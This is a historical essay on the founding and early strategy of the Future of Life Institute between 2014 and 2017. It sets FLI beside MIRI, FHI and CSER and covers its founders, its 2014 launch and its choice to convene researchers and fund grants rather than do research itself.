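# The Founding and Early Strategy of the Future of Life Institute, 2014–2017

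## Organisations working on existential risk before 2014

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit in the United States that tries to steer powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), away from large-scale harm. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and two doctoral students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Three small organisations already worked on the same dangers, and FLI later called them its sister organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tegmark and Aguirre had also spent years awarding research grants through a body they set up for physicists in 2005.

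### Existential risk, superintelligence and AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, gave "existential risk" its usual meaning. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) applies the term to risks that threaten humanity's entire future, through either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. An earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), separates "endurable" risks, where the victims recover or find ways to cope, from "terminal" ones, which destroy the victims or cripple them for good. Even a very large disaster may therefore not be existential. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that a flu virus escaping from a laboratory could kill more than a billion people. Such a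 pandemic would be endurable if the survivors rebuilt, whereas one that left no survivors would be existential.

People in the field mostly expected the danger to come from human technology. In Live Science's *From Human Extinction to Super Intelligence, Two Futurists Explain*, FHI researcher Anders Sandberg reasoned that a typical mammal species lasts a few million years, so natural causes should carry an extinction risk of roughly one in a million per year, or about 0.01% per century. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile *FHI*, a group of risk researchers at a conference in Oxford put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 19%. The gap between the two estimates is almost entirely due to the researchers' judgement about technology. They had chosen to study such disasters, and there is no track record to check their judgement against.

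Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A machine that designed machines better than human engineers do would be a step towards superintelligence, since it could repeatedly improve its own design. Bostrom compared the prospect to our own species' effect on the Neanderthals, to argue that greater intelligence brings power over those who have less, whether or not anyone intends harm.

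AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. One problem is how the designers of an agent that can rewrite its own code can be confident that each new version will keep the goals they gave the first. In 2013 the people most focused on such questions called their work "Friendly AI research". MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) describes the aim of this research as a "stably self-improving artificial intelligence with humane values".

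### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and worked there alone until 2004. According to executive director Luke Muehlhauser in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organisation mostly did outreach from about 2006, through the Singularity Summit conferences and Yudkowsky's essays, then took its present name and turned to technical research in early 2013.

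Much of that research was mathematical logic, and the problem of the self-rewriting agent shows why. Suppose the agent adopts a successor only after proving that the successor will act well. The successor also acts on proofs, so the agent must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s, a consistent formal system cannot prove, as a general rule, that its own proofs are sound. The agent can therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and each generation must use a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on this obstacle in 2013, and several workshops that year addressed it. By Muehlhauser's subjective estimate, MIRI made about as much public progress in 2013 as in all its earlier years together.

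MIRI was an independent nonprofit with no host university, and it worked from an office near the Berkeley campus (MIRI, *2013 in Review*, 2013). At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, but Yudkowsky was the only researcher. By the following spring it had three full-time researchers.

Private donors provided nearly all the funding. The figures in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) add up to about $1.66 million for the year from March 2013. The software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP (valued on the day of the gift), the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000. Together, these three gave just over half the total. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for $227,000. Other individuals gave $690,000, including matching money from companies. MIRI received no grants apart from free advertising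 from Google. When Muehlhauser asked the larger donors how they had first come across MIRI, 21 of the roughly 35 who replied named Yudkowsky's posts on two blogs. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with such ideas.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom set up FHI at the University of Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, as a research group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists. James Martin, a technology consultant and author, gave the university more than £70 million, and Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that a small portion of it funded Bostrom's project. FHI belonged both to the Faculty of Philosophy and to the interdisciplinary school that Martin's gift created, now the Oxford Martin School.

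Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is an insider's history of the institute (FHI), and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They needed papers that other academics would recognise, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and work on catastrophic risk continued alongside it. In 2005 Bostrom and Tegmark published a paper in *Nature* on how likely a cosmic doomsday is. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because a planet that had been destroyed would have no observers. They corrected for this using the dates at which planets form. If such disasters were common, observers should typically find themselves on planets that formed early,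 but the Earth formed fairly late.

AI became FHI's main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

By April 2014 FHI had a yearly budget of about £700,000 and twelve staff, nine of them researchers, according to a document on its finances published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014). Sandberg puts the Oxford Martin School's share of the funding at 60% between 2005 and 2016. The insurer Amlin, which wanted research on the risk of many insurers relying on the same models, gave 20%, and private donors gave the rest. In early 2014 FHI was a year or two from losing its largest funder. Sandberg dates the Martin School's second round of funding to 2012–2014, and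 the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015 as the end of its support.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER began with a conversation in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, when Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. Price later talked to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a Cambridge colleague, and the three men agreed to found a centre at the university. According to Hebden, its website went up in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon expanded its scope beyond AI to synthetic biology, extreme climate change and geoengineering.

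CSER launched publicly in November 2012, before its founders had premises or long-term money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who became CSER's acting manager, described its position about nine months later in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. A Cambridge humanities centre had agreed to host it. A gift from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops, grant writing and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. CSER and FHI had also applied jointly to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, and their bid had passed two rounds.

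In early 2014, CSER consisted of a website, a part-time manager and a list of distinguished supporters. It still had no research team on site in April 2015, though by then Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough money for three postdoctoral researchers to start by that summer. Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined the advisory board, and Price told Hebden that the founders chose such people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Price believed that this had worked and that talk of AI risk had become far more respectable in two years, partly thanks to CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that people wrongly assumed a university simply pays for a centre once famous people have lent it their names.

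### What was missing

None of the three had much standing among people who built AI systems. MIRI had tried hardest to reach technical researchers. By its own count, 35 researchers came to its five workshops in 2013, of whom 15 had a doctorate, three held a university post of assistant professor or above, and almost all were under 30. The leading researchers Muehlhauser talked to complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. Graduate students asked him for research topics, but he wrote that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door".

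FHI, at Oxford, faced doubts among AI practitioners that AI safety had any scientific basis. Its researchers responded by attending and publishing at AI conferences, but changing a reputation this way takes years. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another in September 2013. CSER had leading AI researchers on its advisory board. These links were to individuals, and they gave ordinary computer science departments no reason to take up AI safety.

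Interest was nonetheless growing. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser passed on reports that AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do about the problem. He credited public outreach by FHI, CSER and the newly founded FLI, and Russell's conversations at conferences. The evidence is second-hand, and MIRI had an interest in believing it. The researchers' question was a practical one, but it had no good answer in early 2014. Muehlhauser thought MIRI was the only place that offered full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. Even with Armstrong and Dewey at FHI included, the three organisations employed about five people on technical AI safety.

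MIRI, FHI and CSER were seeking grants themselves and had no grants programmes, so a professor who wanted to stay at a university and put a doctoral student on the subject could not apply to them for funding. MIRI had begun to write grant proposals only in late 2013, and CSER was waiting for a decision on EU funding. FHI's work did not fit the categories that mainstream funders use, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile. A government research council would probably have found it just as hard to categorise a proposal on the control of superintelligence.

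### The Foundational Questions Institute

Tegmark and Aguirre had met the same difficulty in physics, where ordinary funders found some questions about the origin of the universe or the nature of time too speculative. They found a donor and set up the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) to fund such work. Tegmark launched it in October 2005 at a symposium in Berkeley in honour of the physicist Charles Townes. Schwarzschild (2005), in *Foundational Questions Institute*, reported that about $6 million from the John Templeton Foundation would be available over four years. Besides research grants, FQXi planned international conferences, essay contests and "low-hassle minigrants" for travel and workshops.

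FQXi made its first awards in July 2006, giving $2.2 million to 30 physicists at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other leading institutions (*Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics*, Physics Today, 2006). The average award was about $73,000, which is small for a physics grant but can pay for part of a junior researcher's time on a question that the main funders would turn down. The winners kept their university posts, so the founders did not have to hire any physicists.

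The Templeton Foundation, which funded FQXi, promotes the reconciliation of science and religion, and many physicists distrusted it. The physicist Sean Carroll raised the concern in a March 2006 blog post, *The Foundational Questions Institute* (Carroll, 2006), writing that the plan sounded like a great idea but that he had questions about who was paying. Tegmark replied that the donor had no say over the awards, that scientists ran FQXi, and that its choice of grantees was "fully independent" of Templeton's philosophical and religious interests. A scientific advisory panel of very well-known people supported the two directors. Carroll later said that he was satisfied.

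In this arrangement, called regranting, an organisation uses its own selection process to pass a donor's money on to others. It works only if the donor gives up control and applicants believe that the donor has done so, and Tegmark and Aguirre had persuaded both sides. They had also learned to use conferences and essay prizes to build a community around a subject with doubtful standing. FQxI's *About Us* (the organisation has since changed the capitals in its name) now gives its total awards as more than $29 million.

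## How five founders started the institute in 2014

At the start of 2014, Max Tegmark was a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a new popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, to promote. According to the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Max Tegmark*, he was nicknamed "Mad Max" for his unorthodox ideas and love of adventure. He already knew the people who worked on existential risk. He had written the 2005 doomsday paper with Bostrom, and by that spring he was one of CSER's advisers. But he spent little of his working time on the subject until the book tour, when he decided to do more about it.

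### Tegmark's resolution

On the tour, Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, visited MIRI. He told the staff that he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. A few months later Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, could not remember what he had asked for, only that it was more modest than a new organisation with a stellar advisory board. He had not realised he could ask for one.

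Tegmark explained how FLI began in an interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He had spent a lot of time complaining that people did not take AI safety seriously and that it needed to become mainstream. Then, as a New Year's resolution, he promised his wife that he would no longer complain about anything unless he put some time into trying to fix it. He credits this rule with both the founding of FLI and its first conference, in Puerto Rico.

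Tegmark dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, but that cannot be right if it led to the founding of FLI or the Puerto Rico conference. FLI had existed for most of a year by then, and the conference began the next day. New Year 2014 would fit, because the book tour and the founding both followed within months. Tegmark was recalling events from more than seven years earlier, and it seems most likely that he was off by a year.

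He also said that he chooses between causes by multiplying how much difference success would make by the chance of success, then considering what he personally can contribute. He spreads his time over several causes because his first few hours on one can sometimes help a good deal, while later hours help less. Tegmark had no research record in AI in 2014, and his MIT group turned to machine learning only about two years later. At that point he could offer AI safety mostly his acquaintance with prominent scientists and his experience of starting things. Wiblin suggested that his particular talent was finding co-founders who could then work on a project full-time. Tegmark answered "Yeah, maybe" and called himself a doer who gets impatient when people only talk.

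His larger motive came from cosmology. After 25 years of studying the universe, he was struck by how much of it looks dead and how far life might spread with technology that people are close to having. He also thought scientists were responsible for what their fields produce. He said physicists could be proud of lasers and computers, but had also given the world about 13,000 hydrogen bombs.

### The other four founders

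Anthony Aguirre, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics, and already ran FQXi with Tegmark. In an interview with Filan (2025), he recalled that he, Tegmark and a few others had begun to think about the long-term future and how powerful technologies would shape it. They decided to start a nonprofit that might steer those technologies in a better direction. AI was then "just starting to work a little bit", and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities, seemed decades away, and some people thought centuries. Aguirre remembers the subject as theoretical and pleasantly abstract, though he felt that the technology was coming.

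Aguirre also started the forecasting site Metaculus at the same time. Many people put probabilities on future events there, and the site tracks who turns out to be right. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017) lists him as a co-founder of FLI, FQXi and Metaculus. He reasoned that anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what is likely to happen and how different actions would change it. He also wanted to find out who was good at predicting. He later told Filan that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to FLI, because whether an event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes what anyone does. He found it more useful to prepare for a forecast by turning a vague worry into a question with a date and a clear answer.

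Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and a donor to MIRI, had the closest ties to the existing organisations and provided some of FLI's first money. Tegmark said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that Tallinn liked to compare technology to a rocket, because making the engine more powerful is no use without also working out how to steer and where to go. Aguirre described the founders' aim similarly. Since Tallinn lived mostly in Estonia and Aguirre in California, the other three did the daily work in Boston.

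Viktoriya Krakovna had the most training in AI of the founders. She was a doctoral student in statistics and machine learning at Harvard, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, her thesis was on interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. She had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Elizabeth Lowell Putnam prize, which goes to women who do especially well in North America's main university mathematics contest. At FLI she coordinated the volunteers and wrote the announcement that introduced the organisation to people already interested in existential risk.

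Chita-Tegmark was also a graduate student. In the Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a short question-and-answer profile, she credits her husband for her interest in intelligence, biological or artificial, and in activism. She was the only one in the group with a social science background. At first she saw this as an impediment, but she eventually decided that the group needed the perspective. She later did research on how people interact with robots.

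None of the five was an established AI researcher, a weakness they shared with the founders of MIRI, FHI and CSER. Krakovna was still writing her thesis, and the two professors were cosmologists. But the founders had contacts across American science, and Tegmark started to use them before FLI had held a public event.

### March and April 2014

Accounts of the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) date it to either March or May 2014. An older version of FLI's "About us" page dates it to March, when board members and volunteers held their first informal gathering. FLI's *Our history* dates it to May, the month of the public launch. March is the better date for the start of the organisation, because FLI's name was in print before May.

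Tegmark wrote an article on the dangers of AI with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at MIT. Wei quoted a passage from it in *We should take Skynet seriously*, posted on his blog on 22 April. The article compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they arrived, but the four scientists thought people were treating AI in more or less that way. They wrote that little serious research was going on outside small nonprofits, and they named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

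Tegmark used an article by famous scientists to introduce FLI, his own organisation, as the equal of three older ones. This was generous to FLI, which had no researchers and had held its first gathering only weeks before. The article also shows how much the people involved overlapped. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* presented Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as advisers to CSER, and Hawking and Russell also advised FLI.

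The comparison with aliens is persuasive only if human-level AI is about as certain to arrive as aliens who had sent a message saying they were coming. Many people in 2014 doubted that. Aguirre remembers that some put human-level AI centuries away, and Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT colleague, expected it to take 300 years. Someone who agreed with Brooks could reasonably leave the problem to a later generation. But the article's conclusion did not depend on firm dates. It was that AI might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that people should consider what could be done now to improve the odds. A modest chance of human-level AI within decades would be enough to justify some research, given how little there was.

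### The launch at MIT on 24 May 2014

FLI launched publicly on a Saturday evening with a panel discussion called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks" in one of MIT's large lecture halls. The Future of Humanity Institute's advance notice described FLI as being "at MIT", although it was a separate nonprofit and Tegmark was the only founder who worked at MIT. The notice also listed four of the speakers as board members. Of these, only Tallinn was a founder, while Wilczek, the geneticist George Church and the actor Alan Alda were advisers.

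Tegmark contrasted the fame of the pop singer Justin Bieber with the obscurity of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who may have prevented a nuclear war by refusing to agree to the firing of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. FLI gave Arkhipov its first Future of Life Award in 2017. Aguirre explained the organisation's purpose and told the audience that volunteers ran it.

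Alda, who had presented the television series *Scientific American Frontiers* and already knew Tegmark, chaired the discussion. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed the five panellists' topics. Church, who taught at Harvard Medical School, covered synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, and his Harvard colleague Ting Wu covered personal genetics. Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had just published *The Second Machine Age* with a colleague, discussed the wealth that digital technology creates and how unequally people share it. Wilczek covered AI in the near term, including weapons that choose their own targets. Tallinn covered AI in the long term and the "singularity", the idea that self-improving machines might bring change too fast for people to follow.

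AI was the largest subject of the evening, but the panel also discussed genetics and jobs. No panellist was an AI researcher. Russell was on the advisory board, but a physicist and a software engineer explained AI to the audience. No panellist was there to cover nuclear weapons, the one technology on the founders' minds that could already have killed most of humanity. The subject came up through the mention of Arkhipov.

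In his notice of the launch, Tegmark promised a discussion of what people can do now to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks. The April article had ended its warning about AI in almost the same words, but Tegmark's notice applied them to technology in general, listing synthetic biology first and AI second.

FLI's mission statement was just as broad. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reproduced it a week later. FLI aimed "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop "optimistic visions of the future", including ways for humanity to steer its own course. The statement mentions neither a particular technology nor extinction, though CSER and FHI both introduced FLI to their readers as an organisation for reducing existential risk. A general audience at MIT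 was likely to find the optimistic version easier to accept. The broad wording also left the founders free to change subject without rewriting their purpose.

### June to December 2014

The founders wanted a hub on the East Coast of the United States, where none of the three older organisations was based. Soon after the launch, Krakovna described FLI's main activity as a regular brainstorming meeting where local scientists, other researchers and members of the rationalist community (readers of the blogs through which many donors had found MIRI) discussed current and possible projects. Smaller groups then met separately to work on one project each. Local advisory board members came to the meetings, and a few volunteers helped from other cities. Anyone could send suggestions to an "idea bank", although Krakovna warned that FLI could take up only a fraction of them.

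She gave two examples of projects. One was to improve Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk, which a few volunteers could do in their spare time. The other, much larger, was to bring AI researchers together to write safety guidelines and to make AI safety a more mainstream subject. This second project was a plan to address the complaint in Tegmark's resolution.

Krakovna said that FLI was young and trying not to narrow its scope too early, and she did not present it as an AI organisation. Asked which organisation did most to reduce extinction risks from artificial biology, she replied that no single one came to mind, though FLI had a long list of candidates. A donor who asked the same question about AI could have gone to MIRI. In AI, FLI had allies with a worked-out case and a clear idea of what was missing, whereas in biology the founders would first have had to find out who was doing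 what.

FLI's public events over the following months featured the same small circle of people. On 20 August Tegmark answered questions from Reddit users about his book, physics, existential risk and AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* (2014). The Future of Life Institute's *Events work* lists two lectures at Harvard that autumn. Bostrom spoke about *Superintelligence* on 4 September, and Rees spoke about catastrophic risks and the downsides of advancing technology on 6 November. These ordinary university lectures cost little to put on and gave the volunteer group an audience at Harvard as well as MIT.

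By the end of the year, FLI was putting more effort into AI than into any other subject. Its mission had not changed, and Rees's lecture covered risks of every kind, but the conference planned for 2–5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico, was only about AI. The most direct reason is Tegmark's interest, since he has said that he wanted to make AI safety mainstream and used the conference to do it. He also told Wiblin and Harris that biologists had done the best job so far of drawing red lines around what they would not do, and that computer science was the newest field to have a large effect on society. If so, an outsider could add more in computer science, where researchers had barely begun to discuss such rules.

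Events outside FLI probably also drew it toward AI. Bostrom's book gave people a long argument to debate at a time when AI researchers were growing more interested in the subject. None of this committed FLI permanently to AI. It held conferences on nuclear weapons at MIT in 2016 and 2017, and Aguirre told Filan that it had begun concentrating on AI over other technologies only in the previous few years.

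## Why the institute chose to convene rather than do research

After Krakovna introduced FLI online in June 2014, a reader asked how it differed from MIRI, FHI and CSER. She replied that MIRI worked on technical research and had just announced that it was leaving public outreach and strategic research to the other three. Strategic research is the study of how AI might develop and which steps taken now would do most good. She said FHI and CSER put more weight on research than FLI did, while FLI was well placed for outreach because it had many volunteers and good academic connections, and because researchers from nearby Harvard and MIT could take part in its discussions and decisions.

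If all this was true, a fourth organisation could do more by bringing people together than by adding a few researchers. The argument also depends on two assumptions that Krakovna did not spell out: that the field still needed more outreach, and that an organisation can do outreach well without its own researchers.

### What MIRI left to the others

Krakovna's summary was right about outreach but went too far on strategic research. In his plan of 11 June 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI would leave most outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI, Stuart Russell and others, and most strategic research to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers". Neither CSER nor FLI had hired any, so in practice strategic research fell mainly to FHI.

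The correction could count against FLI's choice. If only one organisation was doing strategic research in any quantity, a newcomer might have done more good by hiring people for it. But MIRI (2013) had explained in its strategy for that year that very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute, and that newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Technical research was no easier to enter. Newcomers to MIRI's workshops had found it difficult to contribute, and Muehlhauser thought the work was best done as a full-time career, whereas FLI's volunteers had jobs or were finishing doctorates. The shortage of qualified people and the volunteers' other commitments are better reasons for staying out of research than the one Krakovna gave.

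In April 2013, a year before FLI existed, MIRI decided to cut back its outreach, so it was not making room for FLI. It said that FHI and CSER had the prestige of elite universities, which it could not match, and that it was not clear additional outreach was worth much. The second reason also weighed against founding an outreach organisation. However, MIRI's own outreach had mostly consisted of the Singularity Summits, which brought its ideas to thousands of people. The questions from AI researchers that Muehlhauser passed on in June 2014 suggested that outreach was still worth doing if it reached the right people.

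Muehlhauser attributed the success of FHI, CSER and FLI partly to their university affiliations and "impressive advisory boards". FLI had the board but no affiliation, although he and FHI both described it as being "at MIT". It had held its public launch only eighteen days before he published the plan, so most of the success must have belonged to FHI and CSER.

### Who did what in 2014

Krakovna's comparison with FHI is true of proportions, since FLI had no researchers and outreach took up more of its effort. In absolute terms, FHI did far more outreach. By its own count, FHI produced over 20 publications and policy reports in 2014, and its research was the subject of more than 1,000 media pieces. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists 14 technical papers and reports for that year, along with 15 strategic analyses and five papers on strategy. MIRI still did some outreach, including four talks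 at events for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

| Organisation | Technical AI safety research | Strategic research | Public outreach | Contact with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Main work, with 14 papers and reports in 2014 | Winding down | Cutting back since 2013 | Workshops, increasingly for people who already knew its problems |
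| FHI | Two researchers | Main work on AI, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Over 1,000 media pieces on its research in 2014 | Papers and talks at AI conferences |
| CSER | None | Planned, but waiting for money | Lectures, press coverage and famous advisers | AI researchers among its advisers |
| FLI | None | Some interest, but no researchers | Launch panel, lectures and a newsletter | Planned to gather them to write safety guidelines |

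Several organisations were already telling the public about AI risk. The three older ones mostly had contact with AI researchers one at a time, or through meetings on their own research. Krakovna used "outreach" for both public talks and FLI's plan to bring AI researchers together, but the plan was much more unusual. It also made better use of FLI's advantages, since scientists at Harvard and MIT could suggest whom to invite and volunteers could do much of the organising.

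FLI's finances also favored convening. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. In mid-2014 FLI had some seed money and no paid staff, so it could not have copied either of them. A conference was much cheaper. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI expected to spend at least $150,000 on the second AI safety conference it later planned. That was about a seventh of MIRI's yearly budget, and it would let FLI put a question to dozens of researchers whose salaries others paid.

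### How settled the choice was

In June 2014 FLI had not ruled out research. One reader told Krakovna that MIRI had chosen a narrow path and that FLI could explore other directions alongside it. She replied that FLI was concentrating on outreach "at the moment" but was also interested in strategic questions that might complement MIRI's work. She also warned against narrowing FLI's scope too early, so the plan to gather AI researchers was still one project among several.

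The founders were also inconsistent about what FLI was. Tegmark's April article had listed it as a place of serious research, but Krakovna's account two months later was more accurate. The mission statement fitted her version better, since FLI's stated mission was to catalyse and support research, with no promise that it would do any. That wording also allowed FLI to fund other people's research, but Krakovna's announcement did not mention grants.

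The neat division of labour appears in later accounts. In March 2015 MIRI called the launch of the field a team effort in which each organisation did what it was relatively best at. MIRI said it had defined technical problems and made progress on them, while FHI, CSER, FLI and others did outreach, built coalitions, pitched the field to grant-makers and dealt with policymakers. It admitted in a note that the real division was "more complex", since FHI had made some technical progress and MIRI had done some outreach. By then FLI had held its Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, had promised it $10 million for research, so FLI's role looked more deliberate than it had nine months earlier.

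In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tegmark wrote that the institute "brings together ideas, people and resources", and its spending that year fits the description. Of the $2.9 million it spent, 89% went to grants for AI research and no more than 2% to a separate category called "other research".

The closest FLI came to an in-house research project was a survey by Richard Mallah, a volunteer who later worked for it. According to FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), he arranged hundreds of technical topics in AI safety into a hierarchy, explained each line of research at two levels of detail and supplied nearly 500 references. AI safety researchers contributed suggestions, and the work led to a survey paper and an interactive map. It was scholarship about other people's research, which a convener could use to show newcomers where their own expertise might fit.

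### Judging other people's conclusions

Another reader of Krakovna's announcement concluded that FLI promoted what other existential risk organisations had decided and did no research itself. He asked whether she thought those organisations' conclusions were not worth questioning. He expected some debate between four organisations so closely connected. Krakovna asked what he thought they would disagree about. He did not know, but he doubted that intelligent people thinking about AI risk would all reach exactly the same conclusions as MIRI. He then asked whether FLI would work with intelligent people who disagreed with MIRI on significant points, and nobody replied.

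The lack of a reply does not show much, because online discussions often stop halfway. But the complaint was partly right about what FLI did in its first year. In a November 2014 newsletter, Galef (2014) pointed readers to press articles featuring Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, to Russell's reply in an online debate, and to a report from FHI on a biosecurity meeting. One item covered an activity of FLI's own, an essay contest it had run with FQXi. The research priorities document that accompanied FLI's open letter on AI in January 2015 also borrowed from elsewhere. The appeal *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) describes it as drawing heavily on MIRI's work, though MIRI was then asking for donations and had reason to stress its influence.

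FLI was also badly placed to start a debate with the other organisations because it shared many of the same people. Tallinn had ties to CSER and MIRI as well as FLI, and Bostrom was one of FLI's advisers.

FLI's shortage of AI expertise mattered more for some claims than for others. Its main message in 2014 was that advanced AI might be very dangerous and that too few people were studying the problem. Cosmologists could check the second part by counting researchers, and they could follow the arguments for the first without being able to build an AI system. But only a specialist could judge whether Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle to safe self-improving machines, or whether MIRI was right to spend its time on it. On such questions FLI had only Krakovna, who was still a student, and whatever advice Russell and a few others had time to give.

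FLI therefore ran its greatest risk when choosing between lines of research, and there it relied on other people's judgement. It recruited 16 reviewers to assess applications for its 2015 grants, and Open Philanthropy helped evaluate them. Writing for the public was harder to delegate. In its assessment of FLI's 2016 plans, Open Philanthropy supported a proposed news service on catastrophic risks because press coverage of AI was often unclear and poorly informed. But it did not think FLI's public material so far was very likely to improve that coverage. It added that the work was at an early stage and that its impression could be wrong.

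The grants also partly answer the question that nobody answered in 2014. MIRI received two of the 37 awards listed by the Future of Life Institute. Most of the others went to university researchers with their own approaches, such as Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University, who worked on detecting anomalies, and Percy Liang at Stanford, who worked on detecting when an AI system is failing. A researcher could do either project without accepting MIRI's view of superintelligence. So FLI did work with people whose priorities differed from MIRI's, but this doesn't show that it worked with people who thought MIRI was wrong. A fund for AI safety was unlikely to attract many applicants who thought the whole subject was a mistake.

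### Hosting researchers without competing with them

An organisation without a research programme has some advantages as a host. When MIRI invited computer scientists to a workshop, it asked them to spend days on problems it had chosen. FLI had no theory for guests to reject. It was also not competing with MIRI and FHI to hire the same few people, so those two institutes lost nothing by helping it.

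The guest list in Puerto Rico fits this explanation. According to *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, MIRI, FHI and CSER all took part, along with Russell, Dietterich (then president of the main American association for AI research) and Francesca Rossi (then head of the field's large international conference). Staff from Google DeepMind and Vicarious also came.

But the same people might have come for other reasons. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, praised FLI's network, values and ability to get things done. It wrote that the conference had attracted well-known people with no record of interest in AI safety, and that many of them seemed to take the issue more seriously afterwards. It did not mention FLI's lack of a research programme as an advantage. Since FLI had both good contacts and no rival research, we can't tell from the conference which mattered more. FLI's neutrality also had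 limits, because some of its advisers later won its grants.

Open Philanthropy pointed out that FLI had brought attention and credibility to the risks of AI, but that it was not clear other subjects needed the same thing. Famous physicists had warned about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, for example, so another letter from famous physicists would not add attention or credibility that the subject lacked. In AI, many researchers did not yet treat safety as a respectable subject, so a conference and some well-known signatures could change a good deal.

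### The scientific advisory board

FLI had no scientists on its payroll, so its standing depended on scientists who lent their names. Tegmark recruited the scientific advisory board, and by June 2014 its members included Russell, Hawking, Church and Wilczek. Tegmark and Aguirre had used a similar arrangement at FQxI, where a council of scientists still advises on programmes and a separate board of directors governs the organisation (FQxI, *Our Team*).

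By January 2015 the board also included Musk, Bostrom and Martin Rees, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. Musk had probably joined after June, since a reader of Krakovna's announcement counted only two non-scientists on the board, both actors. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, McAfee's co-author, was a member by the end of 2015. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* gives a total of 14 members in 2017 and also names the Nobel-winning cosmologist Saul Perlmutter.

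FLI's advisory board overlapped with CSER's. Hawking and Russell sat on both. CSER also described Church as its adviser in May 2014, and its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed Musk as one. Rees was one of CSER's founders. At least five of FLI's advisers therefore had a role at CSER or soon gained one. This made it easy for the two organisations to cooperate. It also meant that a journalist who saw the same names on both boards was not seeing two independent groups of supporters.

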